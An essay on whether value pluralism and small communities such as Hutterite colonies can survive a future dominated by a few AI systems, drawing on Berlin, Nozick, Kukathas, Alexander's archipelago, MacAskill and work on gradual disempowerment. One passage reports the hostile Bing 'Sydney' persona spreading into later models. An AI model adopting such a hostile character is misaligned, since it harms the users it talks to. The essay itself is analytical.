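# Can Value Pluralism Survive in a Future Shaped by a Few Powerful AI Systems?

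## What it would mean for value pluralism to survive

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, and that nobody can reduce them to one or rank them fully. People also use the phrase for a world in which groups live by different values side by side. Such groups include Hutterite colonies, whose Anabaptist farmers hold their property in common, and secular communes such as Twin Oaks in Virginia, whose members pool their income. What would it take for these communities to exist in a hundred years, still different from their neighbours, if by then the same few AI systems teach, advise and administer nearly everywhere?

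The colony would need children who stay, the commune would need recruits, and both would need a livelihood and a state willing to leave them alone. AI adds new conditions to these old ones. The colony would have to teach its children in its own terms even if outsiders had trained the system behind every textbook, tutor and exam. If tax offices, hospitals and banks use AI to deal with the public, their systems would have to be able to handle the commune's ninety adults, who have no private incomes. And any teenager with a phone would have a patient, well-informed adviser that nobody in the group helped make.

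Both places are intentional communities, meaning groups that choose to live together because of shared ideals, and both are communes, which also share property or income. They are examples of small divergent cultures, which are groups of tens to some hundreds of thousands of people who live differently from the society around them and pass their way of life on to new members.

### Three senses of pluralism

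Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, gave value pluralism its best-known form, beginning with an attack on its opposite, which he called monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* reduces monism to three claims: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Berlin denied all three. Liberty can conflict with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when nobody has misunderstood anything. He also held that values are incommensurable, by which he seems to have meant that no common measure compares any two of them in the abstract and no rule always puts one value ahead of the rest. Philosophers still dispute whether this idea is coherent. Berlin still thought that all human beings share some basic sense of good and evil, and that the first public duty is to avoid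 extremes of suffering, so he did not conclude that anything goes. Beyond that, people have to compromise case by case.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a consequence for AI. If Berlin is right, no consistent utility function, that is, no formula giving every outcome a single score, can represent human values completely. Suppose a developer scores outcomes like this:

score = w₁ × liberty + w₂ × equality

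The weights w₁ and w₂ have to come from somewhere, and on Berlin's account the values themselves don't determine them. The developer can pick the weights arbitrarily, let them shift with context and risk a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or use a formula that covers only some of the values and present it as complete. This is a fair objection to formulas, but it proves less than it might seem to, because every judge and parent also trades mercy against justice somehow, and Berlin thought they had to. The trouble with a handful of AI systems is that one developer's choice of weights may affect a billion people.

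Disagreement about values is different from value pluralism. The American philosopher John Rawls observed that people who reason freely end up with different religions and philosophies, all of them reasonable. On his view, as *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains it, uniting a society on any one of these doctrines would take oppressive state power. Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, distinguished this from Berlin's thesis and called Rawls's use of the word "pluralism" misleading. Writing in The New York Review of Books, Berlin described Russian thinkers who looked for salvation in the Gospels, science, revolution, Orthodox theology or old Slav ways. They disagreed about nearly everything, but none of them was a pluralist, because they all believed that a solution existed and that people could find it. Values can also conflict when people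 agree. Monks who share every point of doctrine can still find that mercy to a thief is unfair to the brother he robbed.

Value pluralism can also mean a policy of making room for disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* calls political pluralism. Its strongest version holds that all value systems are equally true. A weaker version holds that governments ought to tolerate all of them, and the most common holds that governments ought to tolerate the reasonable ones. A ruler can adopt such a policy without accepting Berlin's thesis. For example, a king who is certain that his faith is the only true one may tolerate heretics because persecuting them would be too expensive. Conversely, a government could accept Berlin's thesis and still impose its own ranking of values, on the ground that its ranking is no worse than any other.

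Berlin thought value pluralism counted against imposing a "right" answer by force, and the political theorist William Galston developed this into a full argument for toleration. Richard Arneson's *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* replies that Galston is wrong. At the least, the step from "no ranking is correct" to "let people choose" needs a further premise, such as that choosing for oneself matters.

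These distinctions show which parts of value pluralism can die out. Berlin's thesis cannot, because if it is true, it stays true even in a world where everyone has come to think alike. But disagreement can fade, and a policy of toleration can outlast the people it was meant for. A state might keep every exemption for religious colonies on the books while the colonies emptied. Rawls expected disagreement to last wherever nobody used force to suppress it, but he never had to consider widely used AI advisers that might narrow it without force. If that happened, politics would shrink too, at least by the standard of Berlin (1969), who held in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that people who agree on ends have only technical questions left to argue about.

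So the question of survival is about groups, and about whether people go on living by different values in fact.

### Four tests of survival

The simplest test of survival is whether a colony still exists in a hundred years, with members who regard themselves as belonging to it. Many communes have failed this test within a few years of their founding.

A group must also pass its way of life on, whether to children or to converts. A usable standard for how much has to carry over is whether new members hold the values that set the group apart. A colony that replaces its horses with tractors can still meet this standard, but one that gives up shared property probably doesn't, even if its members still wear bonnets. Berlin attributed to the philosophers Vico and Herder the idea that a culture is a single whole, so that the way the Portuguese eat, dance, make laws and do their hair has one common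 character that sets it apart from the German way. Taken strictly, that idea is less usable as a standard because almost any change would count as the end of a culture. Berlin in later life endorsed only a milder version.

Every culture changes, usually under outside influence, so the third test is whether the group itself decides on the changes. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes "outcome pluralism", in which an AI system gives varied answers or answers that users can steer, from "procedural pluralism", in which people have authority over how a problem is framed, which categories and evidence count, and how to revise or appeal the result. A colony might have an assistant that answers children in the colony's own religious terms, while a distant developer decides which of their questions are about faith and which are about mental health. The colony would then have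 outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism. This test will be the hardest to apply in practice. If a commune votes to adopt an assistant and ten years later votes to give up income-sharing, an outsider can't easily tell whether the members changed their minds on their own or because of the assistant.

The last test is whether members can leave. Leaving may mean losing property, family ties or a livelihood, and a group can fail the test by making those losses worse as well as by physically keeping people in. Suppose a colony of four hundred people has farmed the same valley for a century. Its schools teach only the colony's dialect and scripture, and nearly all its children grow up devout. The elders hold everyone's identity papers, and when a nineteen-year-old walks to the nearest town, the men of the colony go and bring her back. The colony would count as a success in a survey of surviving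 cultures, but it fails this test because she isn't free to leave.

Berlin would say that exit belongs to the survival of pluralism because pluralism involves choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as holding that people choose between whole ways of life as well as between single values, and that these choices partly make them who they are. In a world of sealed communities, many values would survive, but people would have little choice among them. Still, the exit test is not neutral. Some groups believe that leaving is a catastrophe for the soul, and they would object, with some justice, that an outsider who insists on exit has already ranked liberty above faithfulness. A reader who rejects this fourth test can still use the other three, and will then judge some closed communities far more favorably.

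### How concentrated AI is in late 2026

"The same few AI systems" already fairly describes the assistants people talk to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the leading developers use, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. User numbers come mostly from the companies. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares them, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives the latest count for Google.

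| Developer | Assistant | Users | Computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Claude | about 245 million a month (outside estimate, May 2026) | 1.19 million |
| Meta | Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | 1.00 million |
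| SpaceXAI | Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | 0.62 million |

The figures in the user column are not directly comparable, because each company counts users in its own way. In May 2026 the market researcher Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users, while Google was announcing 900 million. Many people also encounter these systems without opening an assistant. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note that Google's AI search summaries alone reach more than two billion people a month. The paper, several of whose contributors work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single "moral chokepoint".

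Ownership of the hardware is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also finds that the top AI developers probably do not yet use most of the world's total, though their share may grow quickly.

The main counterweight is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A commune that keeps such a model on its own machine doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, because nobody else can withdraw or alter its copy. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on December 3. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and the best American one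 trailed by 177 days. Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026 and six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

Even ten months is very short on the scale of a century, so if small cultures disappear, it is unlikely to be because they couldn't get a capable model. It is more doubtful that they can get one of their own. A downloaded model still carries whatever its developer trained into it, and the popular ones come from a few developers, mostly Chinese. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news report from Beijing, relays figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, showing that developers have built more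 than 170,000 variants on a single base, Alibaba's Qwen family. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so a community that adopts one can't check what went into it.

Some groups have still built their own models. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. Both have resources that a commune of ninety people lacks, but the Māori case at least shows that a small culture can have an alternative to what the large developers offer.

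All these figures describe assistants, chips and models, not how much teaching or public administration already depends on AI. A billion people could ask a chatbot for recipes without their schools or tax offices relying on it. The world in the opening question, where a few systems handle teaching and public administration nearly everywhere, is therefore a supposition about the future, though not a far-fetched one.

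People who take seriously a future shaped by a few powerful AI systems disagree about where it leads. Some think many communities can live under one peaceful order that protects the right to leave. Others expect the AI systems to gradually weaken small cultures without anyone intending it. Some expect AI to let communities cut themselves off from outside people and ideas. Still others think that differing values ought to converge, or that people who hold them should at least negotiate a common settlement.

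## The view that many communities can share one peaceful order

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher at Harvard, made the best-known case for many communities under one limited authority in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rest of the book uses a disputed theory of individual rights to defend a minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud. Nozick kept the last part independent of that theory, so rejecting the theory does not refute his argument about communities.

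### Nozick's argument

In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. People differ in temperament, in ability and in the kind of life they want. Even when they share values, they weigh them differently.
2. Nobody can have every good thing at once, so each community has to give up some goods for others, and no single set of trade-offs will suit everyone.
3. Therefore no one kind of community is best for all.
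4. Even if one were, nobody could work it out in advance. People would have to find it by trying many communities.
5. Therefore the best order is one in which people may found communities, join any that will have them, and leave, and in which nobody may force a way of life on others.

To show how much people differ, Nozick lists many people, including Moses, Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Ayn Rand and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them. Would it have private property? Would parents bring up their own children? How much would religion matter?

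His argument doesn't require all ways of life to be equally good. It works even if one life is objectively best for Moses and another for Yogi Berra, as long as no single community is best for both. That makes it easier to accept than Berlin's value pluralism, because someone who believes in a correct ranking of values can still agree that different people need different surroundings.

Nozick adds that even if one society were best for everyone, nobody could design it in advance. He imagines cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them apply to us too. He prefers what he calls a filter: people try out communities, leave or adjust the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. This gives a reason to let people choose even if some ranking of values is correct, which is part of what Arneson found missing in Galston's case for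 toleration. But the argument assumes that decisions to stay or leave show which communities are good. Young people may leave a colony only because wages are higher in town, or stay because nobody has told them about the town.

The communities don't have to be liberal. A community may limit which books circulate, and a small communist group may require a member who wants to keep his own wages to share them or leave. Nozick denies nations the same power, mainly because people in a small group have to live face to face with a dissenter, while people in a nation mostly just know that dissenters exist. He therefore defends communes, though he is a libertarian. The groups he thinks should get their chance include the Israeli kibbutzim and the Bruderhof, a Christian movement whose members share their property.

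Partly for this reason, the proposal can attract people who agree on little else. Nozick sorts utopians into those who are satisfied if their kind of community exists, missionaries who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and imperialists who would force everyone to join. Only the imperialists have a reason to oppose the proposal. A Hutterite and an atheist who lives in a commune could both support it without agreeing on whether God exists.

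The framework forbids anyone to conquer a small divergent culture, but it doesn't oblige anyone to join or stay. Nozick expected communities to "wax and wane", and he accepted that only one way of life would remain if everybody freely chose it. As Bader observes in *The framework for utopia*, the framework allows diversity without requiring it. The Hutterites, for example, could still disappear within a hundred years if their members grew bored or preferred what other communities offered.

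Nozick derived the framework from a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world by imagining it, along with its inhabitants, and they could imagine worlds of their own and move there. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they think would last. Its inhabitants will keep you only if

what they gain from your membership ≥ what they give up to have you

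In this model, any number of imaginary worlds can compete for you, so their offers rise until you receive as much as you contribute. You stay in a world only if you can't think of a better one that would last.

Nozick himself lists ways in which real life differs from the model. There may be too few people who want the life you want. Communities interfere with one another. Learning about other places and moving to them takes effort and money, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Bader concludes that people may stay in a community they would leave if moving were free, so its stability no longer proves that it suits them.

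Several of these problems would fall to an umpire, a common authority that keeps peace between communities and enforces the right to leave them. Nozick's umpire would stop communities from invading one another and settle disputes they couldn't settle peacefully. He also thought children must somehow learn what else the world offers. He didn't address how to keep such an authority under control, saying he had nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

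### Kukathas and freedom of association

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reached a similar picture in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), but he began from religious conflict instead of utopia. Like early defenders of toleration such as John Locke and Pierre Bayle, he expects people to keep disagreeing about how to live, and he notes that they even dispute whether toleration is the right answer to disagreement. In his view, a free society needs freedom of association, which means that people may live with those whom their conscience leads them to, and nobody may make them live otherwise. He does not need Nozick's premise that different communities suit different people, because his case rests on the claims that forcing people to act against their conscience is wrong and that forcing whole groups into a common culture leads to violence.

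This sets him against most liberal writers on minorities, as Norton explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021). Those writers would grant minority groups special rights to protect their culture and require the groups to respect their members' liberties. Kukathas would do neither. A Hutterite colony could claim no special protection, but the state could not make it give women a vote on colony business, and members who objected could leave.

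Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy of higher and lower authorities, so there is hardly anyone above the groups to settle their disputes. He doesn't rule out a state altogether, although Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) quotes him on his evident sympathy for some kinds of anarchism. Groups tolerate each other at first because fighting is worse, and later, according to Norton's summary, because toleration has become a norm that people take for granted. That may be enough between neighbours of similar strength, but it is less reassuring for a colony of four hundred people in a country of forty million, who could stop tolerating it at any time.

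### Alexander's umpire

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave the archipelago a much stronger authority in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He worried about the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule misses things like tobacco advertising, which leads more people to smoke. If harm includes indirect damage to society, everybody can use the rule against everybody else. People who want to ban gay marriage and people who want to ban religious schools can both point to some harm. Religious freedom let Catholics and Protestants live together without first deciding who was right, and Alexander wanted to do the same for whole ways of life.

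So Alexander imagined a wizard who reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Religious conservatives found one community, social-justice activists another, and dieters a third, which bans leaving an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. A united government (UniGov) handles whatever the communities can't handle alone. The last column of the table gives examples of questions that UniGov's powers would raise, though Alexander doesn't discuss those questions.

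| Power | What UniGov does | A question it would face |
|---|---|---|
| Banning war | Runs an army, which every community helps to pay for, and crushes any invader | Is it an attack to cut off another island's food imports? |
| Handling spillovers | Stops harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions | Does a casino harm the recovering gamblers on the next island? |
| Blocking unwanted media | Lets each community decide how much outside information reaches it | Does this cover a letter from a cousin who left? |
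| Guaranteeing departure | Gives anyone who asks a free ticket out, and destroys a community that uses coercion to keep people | Is it coercion if a mother says she will never speak to her daughter again? |
| Teaching children | Sets child-rearing laws and gives every child a class about the other communities | Which view of the world counts as free of brainwashing? |
| Taxing | Funds itself, and may charge people extra if they use a community's schools and then leave to avoid its taxes | What does a person owe the people who educated her? |

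Alexander thought that conservatives, liberals and leftists could all see their own utopia in this arrangement. His most practical argument, aimed at the left, was that a factory owner will have to treat workers better if they can easily leave for a communally owned factory down the road. He also had doubts, because the real world has no empty archipelago and Americans, who can already choose among fifty states with different laws, rarely move for political reasons. Jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. He recommended only small steps toward the archipelago, such as letting subcultures form online and leaving them in peace.

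### How thin the umpire is

Alexander wrote that UniGov does "very very little" and compared it to the libertarians' night-watchman state. It has few tasks, but each requires a judgement about values, including some judgements that the archipelago was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander wanted to end the quarrels over indirect harm, but UniGov's power over spillovers brings them back whenever the harm reaches another island. Carbon is an easy case because anyone can measure it. The casino is harder, and UniGov can't avoid taking a side, since doing nothing favours the casino.

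The powers also conflict. A community may decide exactly how much contact it has with the outside, except that UniGov sends a teacher to tell its children about all the other islands. A colony that thinks worldly knowledge endangers the soul would want to keep this teacher out. Alexander ranks the child's knowledge above the colony's seclusion. He may well be right, and what communities owe their children is a separate dispute, but the colony had no part in that ranking.

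Even a minimal state isn't neutral in every respect. Bader concedes that any common authority imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different authority. He claims only that no state more extensive than the minimal one is compatible, in principle, with everyone living in the kind of community they would choose for themselves. Wishes about how other people live conflict, so they have to go unsatisfied. UniGov fails this standard, since nobody can choose a community without the compulsory class. Nozick's own demand that children learn about the alternatives arguably fails it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in a late book that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. It isn't obvious that a class for every child would fall under it.

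Kukathas (2009), in *Two constructions of libertarianism*, argued that libertarians have to choose between a Union of Liberty and a Federation of Liberty. In the Union, communities must meet strict standards of voluntary membership. Because children never chose the group they grew up in, the authority enforcing those standards would have to limit sharply what groups may do, and it could become a strong power with little respect for dissenting traditions. In the Federation, communities face no such standards, and some of them will be oppressive. Kukathas preferred the Federation. The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester called the dilemma "alleged" and also rejected the argument that a single legal monopoly is inevitable. Still, UniGov looks a good deal like the Union. The political theorist Jacob Levy argues in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas* that the same split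 runs throughout liberal thought, between liberals who mainly fear the centralising state and those who mainly fear the power of custom, religion and local groups.

Even an umpire with few tasks must be able to defeat the strongest community if it is to protect all the others. Suppose that one island has forty million people and another has four hundred, and that strength is proportional to population. An umpire that can hold back the large island is then at least a hundred thousand times as strong as the small one. The large island might restrain the umpire by withholding taxes or soldiers, but the small one contributes too little to have that leverage. The communities that most need an umpire therefore have the least control over it.

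Alexander says openly that UniGov would burn the city of a community that kept people from leaving, but he says much less about who would command that force. On the forum LessWrong, a critic with the username EverythingWrongWithSSC asked who would control the army and set the curriculum, and objected that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Other members answered that the archipelago is a model for judging whether a real decision moves towards or away from free association. That reading is fair, since Alexander himself calls the scheme impractical, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build such an order.

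A defender could stop calling the shared order "thin" and keep most of the argument. An order with six contestable powers still leaves people far more freedom than a state that prescribes one way of life. But the defender would then have to say who makes the contestable judgements and how a community can appeal against them. Alexander doesn't have to answer these questions because he imagines a wizard in charge.

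### Viatopia and Ramsahoye's grid

Nozick's picture has become popular among people who think about advanced AI. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) surveys writing on AI alignment, effective altruism and related movements, and judges that Nozick's picture is arguably the closest they have to a consensus on what a good future would look like.

A related idea is "viatopia", which the philosopher William MacAskill defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stage at which society is on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where to go. MacAskill distrusts detailed utopias because later generations have usually found them appalling. He also thinks that solving problems one at a time won't be enough once superintelligence,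 meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field, raises many huge problems at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, a low risk of catastrophe, open options, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments win, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

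For Nozick, the whole order exists for the sake of the communities, whereas in a viatopia, diversity seems to matter largely because nobody knows yet which future is best. The difference could be important to a Hutterite colony, which should expect constant pressure to change its mind in a society that encourages everyone to reflect on their values and helps the better arguments to win. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, MacAskill said that religious fundamentalists might not want to risk their faith by considering the alternatives.

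In the same interview, MacAskill said he favours distributing power widely, though he considers the question of who should hold it open. He argued that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and would be less likely to correct them without equals who push back. Some people who worry about catastrophe instead want a single powerful actor who can stop everyone else from building bioweapons or uncontrollable AI. MacAskill liked the interviewer's comparison with the American constitutional convention. As he remembered it, about forty people debated there for three months and agreed on a set of procedures. The comparison is less encouraging for small cultures, since the Native American nations had no delegates at the convention.

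Ramsahoye takes up Nozick's framework more directly and asks what would keep it stable. He describes a civilisation by two variables. Cultural integrity is how well its communities pass their values on to children and newcomers. Permeability is how easily people and ideas cross the borders between communities. Combining high and low values gives four outcomes:

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
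|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Enclosure: each community keeps its values, and nobody can leave | "Meta-utopian uplift": distinct communities, with free movement between them |
| **Low integrity** | Collapse: communities lose their identity, and nothing from outside can revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Ramsahoye describes several ways AI could bring about a takeover. A country that wins the race to build advanced AI might impose its culture by force or by personalised propaganda. An unusually catchy set of ideas might spread without anyone intending it, or everybody might adopt one attractive vision of the good society. AI could also produce enclosure if governments used it to screen every message that crosses a border. Ramsahoye thinks today's world is closer to enclosure than to uplift, because states restrict migration and own nearly all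 the land where people might start new societies.

Ramsahoye's grid sorts possibilities but doesn't assign them probabilities. It also gives a whole civilisation one position, so a world of sealed colonies among open cities could have the same position as a world in which every border is half open, although the difference would matter to people in the colonies. The most useful part is Aaron Aggarwal's passage on what he calls the symmetry problem. A community that filters information and closes its borders to avoid a takeover also traps its members and silences dissent, and if it opens up again, the danger of takeover returns. According to Aggarwal, a safe region between these two dangers exists only if communities can defend themselves selectively, and he leaves open whether they can.

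Ramsahoye's proposed umpire is a democratic world federation that would protect free movement and contain cultures with strong universalist or expansionist tendencies. If defences against their influence proved too weak, he would exclude such cultures from the cooperative order, and he even mentions "elimination". On a plain reading, this rule could apply to Christianity and Islam. Nozick, by contrast, welcomed missionaries, and Bader stresses that the minimal state forbids imperialist behaviour but not imperialist communities.

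For decisions at this scale, Ramsahoye suggests a parliament of AI representatives, each modeling and arguing for one culture's values. He doesn't say who would train them. At present, each culture would probably have to depend on one of a few developers, and MacAskill says that even in the leading companies only a few people are mainly responsible for an AI system's character. A colony of four hundred would have to trust those people to build it an honest advocate.

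## The view that a few AI systems will wear small cultures down

People who expect AI to wear small cultures down mostly have in mind a gradual loss that could happen without anyone attacking a small community or even disliking it. An umpire could stop every invasion and pay for every departure, and all its small communities could still disappear. Their children would grow up with the same songs and the same helpful tutors and advisers as children everywhere else, until the communities kept their names and land but little that their neighbours found strange.

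### Cultures have needed people to carry them

Some beliefs, customs, songs and stories are copied more than others, and until now none could last without people to carry them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence has protected people. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spread partly because the people who used it did well. A harmful custom could also spread, through fear or force, but if it ruined the community that practised it, it usually disappeared too. Nobody planned this process, and it often worked badly, but it kept human cultures broadly useful to people.

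Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create works, choose them, take them in and repeat what was in them. AI is the first technology that could take over all of these roles. A story might then spread because AI systems produce it easily and pass it on to one another, whether or not it benefits people. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. AI systems had helped spread a piece of culture, though the harm was small.

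Kulveit and colleagues worry about humanity as a whole, so applying their argument to a Hutterite colony is an inference. The old safeguard never protected small cultures as such, since it worked by letting communities fail. But a colony's way of life has also depended on its members to teach the hymns and preach the sermons. An AI system could preserve every hymn and sermon in an archive after the last Hutterite had left, but the culture would not have survived.

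In a milder outcome, a small culture could produce more than ever but have less and less say over its own future. Kulveit and colleagues point to the Indigenous peoples of North America as a precedent. Their artists now have better tools, wider audiences and closer ties with other tribes, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist cultural change to lose ground to those who don't. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people notice when they lose a job or a vote, but may experience a change in culture as a change of mind, because culture shapes what they want. This is plausible but hard to test, because contented young colonists would fit the theory as well as distressed ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and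 leave out backlash, organised opposition and open conflict. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But they can't show how strong resistance would be, and groups such as the Amish, who decide together which machines to allow, have a lot of practice at resisting.

The general argument doesn't specify how a particular colony would lose its way of life. That could happen in at least four ways, which call for different defences.

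### A common supplier

The leading developers train their models on much the same text, most of it in English. English made up about 92–95% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, two older American models, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025). The models pick up the ordinary assumptions of that text, and their answers reflect those assumptions unless the models are told otherwise. Some of those answers go online and become training data for the next models.

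For example, a Hutterite teacher who asks an AI system for ten sums about money may get ten about children with pocket money, although no child in her colony has any. She can easily correct that, but the province's textbook and exam writers may be using the same system, and so may her pupils for their homework.

In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) compares this to German scientific forestry, an example she takes from the political scientist James Scott. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared away the undergrowth. Yields rose, and the method became a world standard. Generations later the soil was poorer, disease and storms did more damage, and the forests began to die.

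The comparison is weak in one respect, because the foresters eventually suffered from their own planting when the timber died, whereas a developer loses very little when a colony becomes ordinary. The nearest equivalent for developers is "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on AI output lose the rarer parts of the original data. That gives developers a reason to want varied human writing, but four hundred farmers supply little of it.

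Competition should help, since a rival can offer an assistant that doesn't keep writing about pocket money. But a single colony is a tiny market, and assistants trained on the same text may well share its assumptions. Today's assistants will write about common property if the teacher asks, so defaults matter most for people who don't know what to ask for, above all children.

### Dependence

A community usually adopts an outside system because it is better or cheaper than what it had. People then stop learning the old way, sometimes before the new system is ready, because few will train for work that a machine is about to take over. The community gradually fits its records and routines to the system, and after some years it can't refuse a change the supplier makes.

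Imagine that a colony's clinic uses AI to keep its records and plan treatment, and that families there make serious medical decisions together. Then an update requires each patient to decide alone, on a private screen. The nurses dislike this, but they can't alter the software, and the last nurse who could run the clinic on paper has retired. The new rule may be better for some patients, but the colony didn't choose it.

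*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) warns that models built mainly on Western sources tend to mistranslate and misrepresent Indigenous cultures. For the paper, researchers worked with educators in Hawaiʻi to design tools for checking AI output. A teacher with such a tool can document an error, but she can't correct it in a model that someone else owns.

The best reply to the worry about dependence is that communities can run their own models. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the French telecommunications company Orange adapted downloadable models to Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. They trained the models on a single machine with either two H100 chips or one newer H200, and their larger models competed with much bigger commercial systems. They kept the models small so that organisations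 could run them on their own premises, partly because Senegalese law can restrict the use of foreign cloud services.

The hardware was therefore modest, but Wolof text was scarce. The team could collect only 13 million tokens (word fragments) of raw Wolof, which proved too little when they tried an extra stage of training on plain text. They started from Alibaba's Qwen model. For the main training, they used Google Translate to turn public collections of instructions and dialogues into Wolof, and these translations made up nearly three quarters of the final training text. They also trained some versions on 233,804 pairs of better and worse answers, about 98% of which were in English and none in Wolof. The resulting model produces good Wolof, but it learned what counts as a good answer largely from non-Wolof sources.

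Other projects have kept more control over their material:

- *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a model for Luganda, a Ugandan language, that its developers built from scratch on local texts and released under an open licence.
- *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT* (2026) presents a translation system for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language. Its makers took their genuine Q'eqchi' text only from public dictionaries that the community had compiled and from partners who gave permission. They designed the system for consumer hardware so that speakers can run it themselves.
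- Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026), in *Typhoon-S*, offer a recipe, tested on Thai, for institutions that must keep control of a model on a limited budget.

According to *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), communities that lack money and skills work around this by forming research collectives. Several dozen Hutterite colonies could presumably do the same.

Locally built models don't always suit local cultures better, though. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment* tested models from six countries and found that some did significantly worse on their own country's language and culture than foreign models did. Calling a product "sovereign" also doesn't mean that a community controls it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Nvidia uses the label for its own multilingual models, and argues that talk of preserving cultures can disguise efforts to extract cheap data work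 from the people in them.

All these projects are about language, and most serve far more people than a small divergent culture has. A colony or commune whose members read English has an easier task in one respect, because the best models already work well in its language. It still needs a model whose answers take its values seriously, and a few pages of instructions might achieve much of that. No one knows whether such instructions would keep working through years of children's questions.

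### Selection for attention

Owning a good tutor won't help a colony whose children would rather spend their evenings with something else. For example, a colony might sing together every Sunday, using hymns that take years to learn. An AI system can give each child endless songs to suit her mood, at almost no cost, and a platform that ranks songs by how long people listen will put those first. Fewer children then come to the singing, and it gets worse, which gives them another reason to stay away. A generation later nobody can teach the harder hymns, although nobody ever decided to give them up.

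Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, built a simulation of a similar trap. In each generation, every simulated person copies the most skilled person within reach:

new skill = skill of the person copied − average copying error + random variation

Light users of AI take suggestions but do the work themselves, while heavy users let AI do most of it. In one comparison, light use cut error by 20% and variation by 5%, and heavy use cut both by half. Heavy users did better at first because they made fewer mistakes. But progress depends on the rare person who becomes better than their teacher, and less variation means fewer such people, so the light users overtook the heavy users after 18 generations.

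By then it may be too late, because people also copy the habits of whoever is currently doing well. When everyone could learn from everyone, heavy use took over completely. Light use spread reliably only when people did more than about 90% of their learning within their own group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that society should keep boundaries between organisations and train many specialised models instead of a few general ones.

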